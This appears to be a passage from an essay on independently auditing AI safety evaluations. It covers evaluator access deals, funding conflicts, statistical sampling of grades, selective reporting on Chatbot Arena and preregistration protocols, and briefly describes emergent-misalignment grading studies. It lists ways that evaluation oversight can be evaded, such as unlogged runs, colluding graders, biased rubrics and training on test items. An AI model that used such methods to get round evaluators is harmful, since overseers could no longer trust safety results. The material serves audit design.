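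Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced a much more open arrangement with METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the details. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

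METR's access is the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publishing |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. So the evaluator with the most relevant expertise for judging a biology exercise currently needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

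OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to selected models, training data and evaluation results. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

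Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says that a team ran a safety test five times and reported the best result. If the logs contain all five runs, Apollo can publish the finding. If the team deleted four of them and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. Good records would therefore let an auditor publish more of what it learns from employees.

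Six people couldn't check everything, even with unlimited access. Zhang's experiment alone produced 28,812 verdicts. At one minute per verdict, checking them would take each person two 40-hour weeks, and agent transcripts take far longer to read than chatbot answers. An auditor has to rely on samples, so publishing the coded verdicts as well would let other people look for patterns the auditor missed.

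### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The main weakness of full access is that the public can't see what the auditor saw and has to trust the auditor's judgement. That judgement is harder to trust when the company under review selects the auditor, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do.

Money can add to the problem. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there is no settled funding system and that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect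 to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, so Accenture will have a lot of business to lose if the relationship goes badly.

An evaluator can also depend on a company for access. METR says that AI companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models) for its research. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could stop giving it access. METR has still published inconvenient results. In November it estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and Mowshowitz used that estimate to dispute the company's claim that the factor was below 2.

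Some safeguards already exist. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team works separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those colleagues can't see its work. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One big difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. Much of the conflict of interest would go away if auditors were assigned to developers by a government body that paid the auditors from a common fund, even if they saw the same records.

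### Legal duties

Most of this disclosure is voluntary. STREAM and the Canadian guidance are not binding, and Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated their own agreements with evaluators. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets stricter requirements for the tests themselves. An appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A developer could hardly show that a graded result is reproducible without keeping the rubric and the grader's settings. But a test can be repeated without the original verdicts, so this requirement alone wouldn't guarantee that an auditor could see them.

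Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How useful those audits are for checking grades will depend on which records developers keep and what auditors can demand.

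## Whether an audit of grades can find error and manipulation

An auditor with full access to the grading records can catch many wrong or altered grades, but some kinds of manipulation leave nothing in the records to find. A sensible audit has six steps, with the cheapest first:

1. Confirm that the set of records is complete.
2. Recompute the score from the raw verdicts.
3. Review every edit.
4. Regrade a sample of responses without seeing the original verdicts.
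5. Compare the new grades with the old ones.
6. Estimate how much the differences would change the published figure.

### Completeness, arithmetic and edits

Graders A and B should have left 400 verdicts, two for each of the 200 responses. An auditor who looks only at the log can't tell whether the evaluator left out a batch of responses. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling in company audits, describes the same problem in accounting. Sampling the recorded items can't reveal omitted ones, so the auditor has to start from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. In a safety evaluation, that source could be the original list of test items or the model provider's record of the requests it received.

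If some grades are missing, the standard suggests checking whether the conclusion would change if all the missing items were wrong. Suppose the evaluator published a harmful rate of 2% for 200 responses, counting only the 4 that both graders flagged, and 3 other responses have no readable verdicts. If all 3 were harmful, the rate would be 7 out of 200, or 3.5%. The missing verdicts don't matter if the developer promised to stay below 5%, but if the limit was 3%, someone has to grade those responses.

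Recomputing the score takes seconds. The auditor should use the rule that the evaluator chose before the test and then try the others, since A and B's verdicts can give 2%, 6% or 10% depending on the rule. If the evaluator chose the "both must flag" rule after seeing the verdicts, the 2% is misleading even though the arithmetic is correct.

For each edit to a grade, the auditor should check who made it, whether the score was already known, and which way the edit moved the score. Ten edits made before scoring, five in each direction, look like ordinary corrections, but ten changes from harmful to safe the day after the evaluator calculated the score would be a very bad sign. The auditor should also recompute the score with every edit reversed. These checks depend on a tamper-evident edit history.

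### How many grades to check

Suppose an auditor checks some randomly chosen grades and finds no errors. With 95% confidence, the error rate in the full set is below:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 / number of grades checked)

For 300 grades, the formula gives 0.99%. If 1% of all grades were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of grades checked gives roughly the same result as the formula. The table applies the formula to an evaluation the size of Zhang's, with 28,812 verdicts.

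| Grades checked, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong grades there could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5.0% | about 1,430 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 850 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 290 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 90 |

If the auditor finds 3 errors in 300 grades, the best estimate is 1% and the upper limit rises to 2.6%.

These limits hold only if the sample is drawn at random from all the grades. If the evaluator picks the 300 grades, or first removes the hazardous responses, the limits don't cover the grades left out.

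Whether a 1% rate of wrong grades is low enough depends on the published rate of harmful responses. If the published rate is 30%, the true rate could be as low as 29% or as high as 31%. If it is 2%, the true rate could be as low as 1% or as high as 3%.

Random samples are also bad at catching a few deliberate changes. If someone altered two of A and B's 400 verdicts, a random sample of 100 would have a 44% chance of including at least one of them. Comparing the log's hash with one recorded before the changes would show that something had changed.

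An auditor can realistically expect 300 correct grades in a row when the check is clerical, such as whether the recorded grade matches the model grader's raw output. But when judging harm, A and B disagree on 8% of responses, so an auditor who regraded 300 similar responses might disagree with A on about 24 of them even if no one had done anything wrong.

### Regrading a sample blind

The person who regrades the sample shouldn't see the original verdicts, the name of the tested model or the published score. Someone who sees "safe" next to a response may just accept that verdict.

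PCAOB's standard lets auditors examine the most important items individually and sample the rest in groups of similar items. For A and B, the auditor could have an expert regrade all 20 responses that either grader flagged, and a random 60 of the 180 that both called safe. The results might look like this:

| A and B's verdicts | Responses | Regraded | Harmful on regrading | Estimate for the whole group |
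|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Split | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| Both safe | 180 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 13 | 17 |

The expert checked a third of the "both safe" group and found 2 harmful responses, so the estimate for the whole group is 6. Financial auditors extrapolate in the same way. In the standard's example, an auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in one twentieth of the items projects $60,000 for the whole set.

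The estimated harmful rate is therefore 17 out of 200, or 8.5%, compared with the published 2%. The number of harmful responses in the "both safe" group could plausibly be from 2 to 18, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 6.5% to 14.5%. If the expert is right, even the bottom of that range is more than three times the published figure.

If the auditor had regraded only the 16 disputed responses, the estimate would have been 11 out of 200, or 5.5%, and the auditor would have missed every response that both graders wrongly called safe. Audits of model graders are prone to this error because the graders share many of their mistakes. In Afrasyab's medical test, the stricter clinician rejected 8 replies that all four model graders had approved. An auditor who checked only disputed replies would have found none of these 8.

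Medical statisticians call the practice of rechecking only the disagreements "discrepant resolution". It can make a test look better than it is, and the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on its problems. Suppose a model grader agrees with an expert on 184 of 200 responses, and a second expert reviews the other 16 and sides with the model on 8. Agreement rises from 92% to 96%. Because only the disagreements were rechecked, agreement could not have fallen, even if the second expert had decided by tossing a coin.

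*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compared a new test for respiratory infections with an established one and used a third test to check 86 disagreements between them. The third test agreed with the new test on 55, but the researchers rightly didn't reclassify any results, partly because they had used the third test only on disputed specimens. The remedy is to also recheck a random sample of the items on which the first two methods agree. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits this idea to Meier in 1998 and shows how to estimate a test's accuracy from the results.

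The auditor should also look at the direction of the differences between old and new grades. Suppose the expert disagrees with A on 20 responses. If A was more lenient than the expert on 10 and stricter on 10, this is probably ordinary disagreement. If A was more lenient on 17, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split at least that lenient in only about one in 800 such audits. But A could be honestly lenient, and the auditor can't determine A's motive from the grades alone.

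### A public spreadsheet of grades

In *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, the pseudonymous researcher jfpio published a spreadsheet of grades that outsiders can audit. The post is about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly. The tested model had learned to give risky financial advice. Researchers commonly have a model grader score each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and count a response as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

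jfpio generated 400 responses and had three models grade the same set:

| Grader | Counted as misaligned | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 of 396 | 9.85% |
| GPT-OSS | 23 of 400 | 5.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 400 | 0.50% |

An auditor can see that the first row counts only 396 responses, so four are missing. Counting all four as misaligned would raise GPT-4o's rate to 10.75%, and counting none of them as misaligned would lower it to 9.75%, so they barely affect the result. The auditor can also recompute the rates with different cut-offs, because the spreadsheet has each grader's scores for all the responses.

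The scores can't show which grader is right, so jfpio labelled 100 of the responses by hand. By these labels, GPT-4o was usually right when it called a response misaligned but missed some cases, GPT-OSS flagged fewer, and Llama was almost unusable at this cut-off. There was only one human annotator, and the human rule also required the response to be sensible for an AI assistant. Some of the graders' apparent mistakes may therefore be differences in definition.

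As jfpio makes clear, the 100 responses also can't give an overall rate of misalignment. jfpio deliberately chose many that a grader had flagged, that the graders disagreed about or that were close to the cut-off. The regraded sample for A and B was skewed in a similar way. The expert found 13 of its 80 responses harmful (16%), but the estimate for all 200 was 8.5%, because the sample contained every suspicious response and only a third of the rest. The auditor could still estimate the overall rate by knowing what share of each group the sample covered. For jfpio's data, someone could label a random sample of the other 300 responses, scale up the result and add it to the count from the first 100.

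Even a good audit couldn't repeat the original grading. The paper that introduced this model reported a rate of about 21.5%, using as its grader an older version of GPT-4o that jfpio could no longer access. jfpio got 9.85% with both new responses and a newer grader, so nobody can tell how much of the drop each caused.

### What the records can't show

| Problem | What the grading records show | What else the auditor needs |
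|---|---|---|
| Changed grades | The old and new verdicts, if the log is tamper-evident | The reason for the change |
| Outlying grader | Much stricter or more lenient verdicts than the others' | Expert labels, to find out who is right |
| Switch of grader or rubric after seeing results | The version and time of each verdict | The date when someone first saw the results |
| Unlogged runs | Nothing | The provider's records, or advance registration |
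| Collusion between graders | High agreement | Blind regrading by an outsider |
| Biased rubric | Consistent grades | Experts who judge the responses without the rubric |

A public log can make a change in scoring rules easy to see. Arena, a website that ranks AI models, keeps one called *Leaderboard Changelog*. On October 12, 2026, Arena changed how it scores an agent's use of the command line. A model grader replaced a set of fixed rules for detecting failures, and the new score, unlike the old one, gives credit for avoiding failures altogether. Many models' scores changed. Arena gave sensible reasons for the change and planned to publish past scores recalculated under the new method. Outsiders could then check which models gained and decide whether they believe the reasons.

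Collusion is much harder to detect. If A and B privately agree to call every borderline response safe, their kappa will probably go up, and a reader who trusts agreement will trust the score more. A biased rubric is also hard to detect. Suppose it counts any response with a warning as safe, even if the response then explains how to make a weapon. A and B could apply it perfectly, and an auditor who regraded the responses with the same rubric would confirm their verdicts.

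Unlogged runs may be the most serious gap. If only the best of five runs is logged and published, an auditor who checks it will find genuine responses, honest grades and correct arithmetic.

### Selective reporting on a chatbot ranking

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this problem at Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The site ranked chatbots by users' votes on which of two anonymous answers was better, so the ranking measured users' preferences, not safety. Developers could test unreleased models there under anonymous labels and didn't have to publish the scores.

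The researchers sampled the site's head-to-head comparisons from January to March 2025 and counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The public ranking didn't list these versions, so the count shows that evidence from outside the published record can reveal unpublished tests.

To show how much a developer could gain by publishing only its best score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

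The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two figures from their simulation that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

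The operators also correctly point out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose between two scores that differ only by luck will publish the higher one.

They also reject the charge of favouritism. They say that the testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the researchers work. Singh and colleagues disclose that Cohere had submitted models to the ranking, and report finding no private tests by academic labs.

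Before the paper came out, the operators had said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. They released more than 2,000 head-to-head results for public review and added the publicly available version to the site. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

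Singh and colleagues' main recommendation was to ban developers from withdrawing scores. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions of an unreleased model, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before testing finishes. But if a model's votes come from before its release, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score published just before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

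New votes are a reasonable remedy for luck in a ranking that is continually updated with them. A safety score is usually a single published figure, so any luck in it remains. The equivalent remedy would be to run the evaluation again after the developer has chosen which model to release, because a new run is unlikely to repeat the luck of the best earlier one.

### Registering an evaluation before it starts

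An auditor can detect missing runs more easily if the evaluator has to announce each run in advance. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a system of this kind, the Discovery Certification Protocol. They designed it for AI research agents, to test whether a result really depended on the agent's experiments. It has four parts that matter for auditing:

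- **Registration:** before the run, the team fixes the task, model, budget, scoring rules and statistical analysis.
- **Sealed scores:** the agent commits to its final output before anyone reveals the scores.
- **Ledger of attempts:** every attempt that starts stays in the records, including timeouts, invalid outputs and crashes.
- **Offline replay:** a program recomputes each decision from the saved records, without running the agent again.

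The protocol involves two main decisions. "Core" is whether fresh agents can match the result without seeing the original agent's experiments, and "Evidence" is whether real experimental feedback improved the results. In the main audits, 96 agents tried the Core test and none succeeded, so the chance of success was below 4.7% with 99% confidence, by the same formula as for the 300 correct grades.

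The replay program reproduced every saved decision in all 11 of the team's audit bundles. This shows that the decisions follow from the records, but not that the records are true. The team collected and replayed its own data, no independent authority took part, and no audit received a formal certificate.

The records also show where the team changed something after an audit had begun:

| Audit | Original decision | Reported decision | What changed |
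|---|---|---|---|
| Database indexing | Core pass, Evidence inconclusive | Both pass | The team corrected how its software applied a registered rule |
| Virtual catalyst | Both pass | Both pass | Nothing |
| Yacht data | Core pass, Evidence inconclusive | The same | Nothing |
| Radar data | Core pass, Evidence inconclusive | The same | A new rule for timeouts, added before the Evidence scoring |
| Bean data | Core inconclusive, Evidence not evaluated | Both pass, labelled exploratory | A new rule for stray files, added after the Core scoring |

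Both changes that affected a decision turned it into a pass, a pattern that should worry an auditor. The explanations for the changes are plausible. In the bean audit, for example, one agent had created an extra file in a reserved folder. Readers can judge the explanations because the team kept the original decisions and dated the changes. Without those records, the bean audit would have looked like an ordinary pass.

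Most of this would apply to safety grading. The evaluator would register the model version, test items, graders, rubric, number of runs and rule for combining verdicts. An outside body would number each run before it started, and crashed runs would keep their numbers. If a developer published run 5, an auditor could ask for runs 1 to 4. The graders would commit to their verdicts before anyone calculated the score, and anyone with those verdicts could repeat the calculation.

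A replay would be less informative for safety grading than for the research agents. Programs scored the agents' outputs, so an auditor can repeat part of the judging exactly. In a replay of A and B's evaluation, the auditor could only redo the arithmetic.

Ning and colleagues also set a fixed limit on the chance of a false conclusion and divide it among their statistical checks. Each registered audit uses up its share once it starts, even if it never finishes. A safety evaluator could do the same with repeated runs, so that a developer allowed five attempts would face a stricter standard on each one.

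A developer could still run the test secretly before registering. This wouldn't improve its chance of a lucky result, because the registered run would be a fresh draw. But the developer could use the secret runs to train the model on the test items, and the registered run would then make the model look safer than it is. Ning and colleagues propose that an independent authority hold the sealed test. Safety evaluations need the same protection whenever the developer could otherwise see the items.
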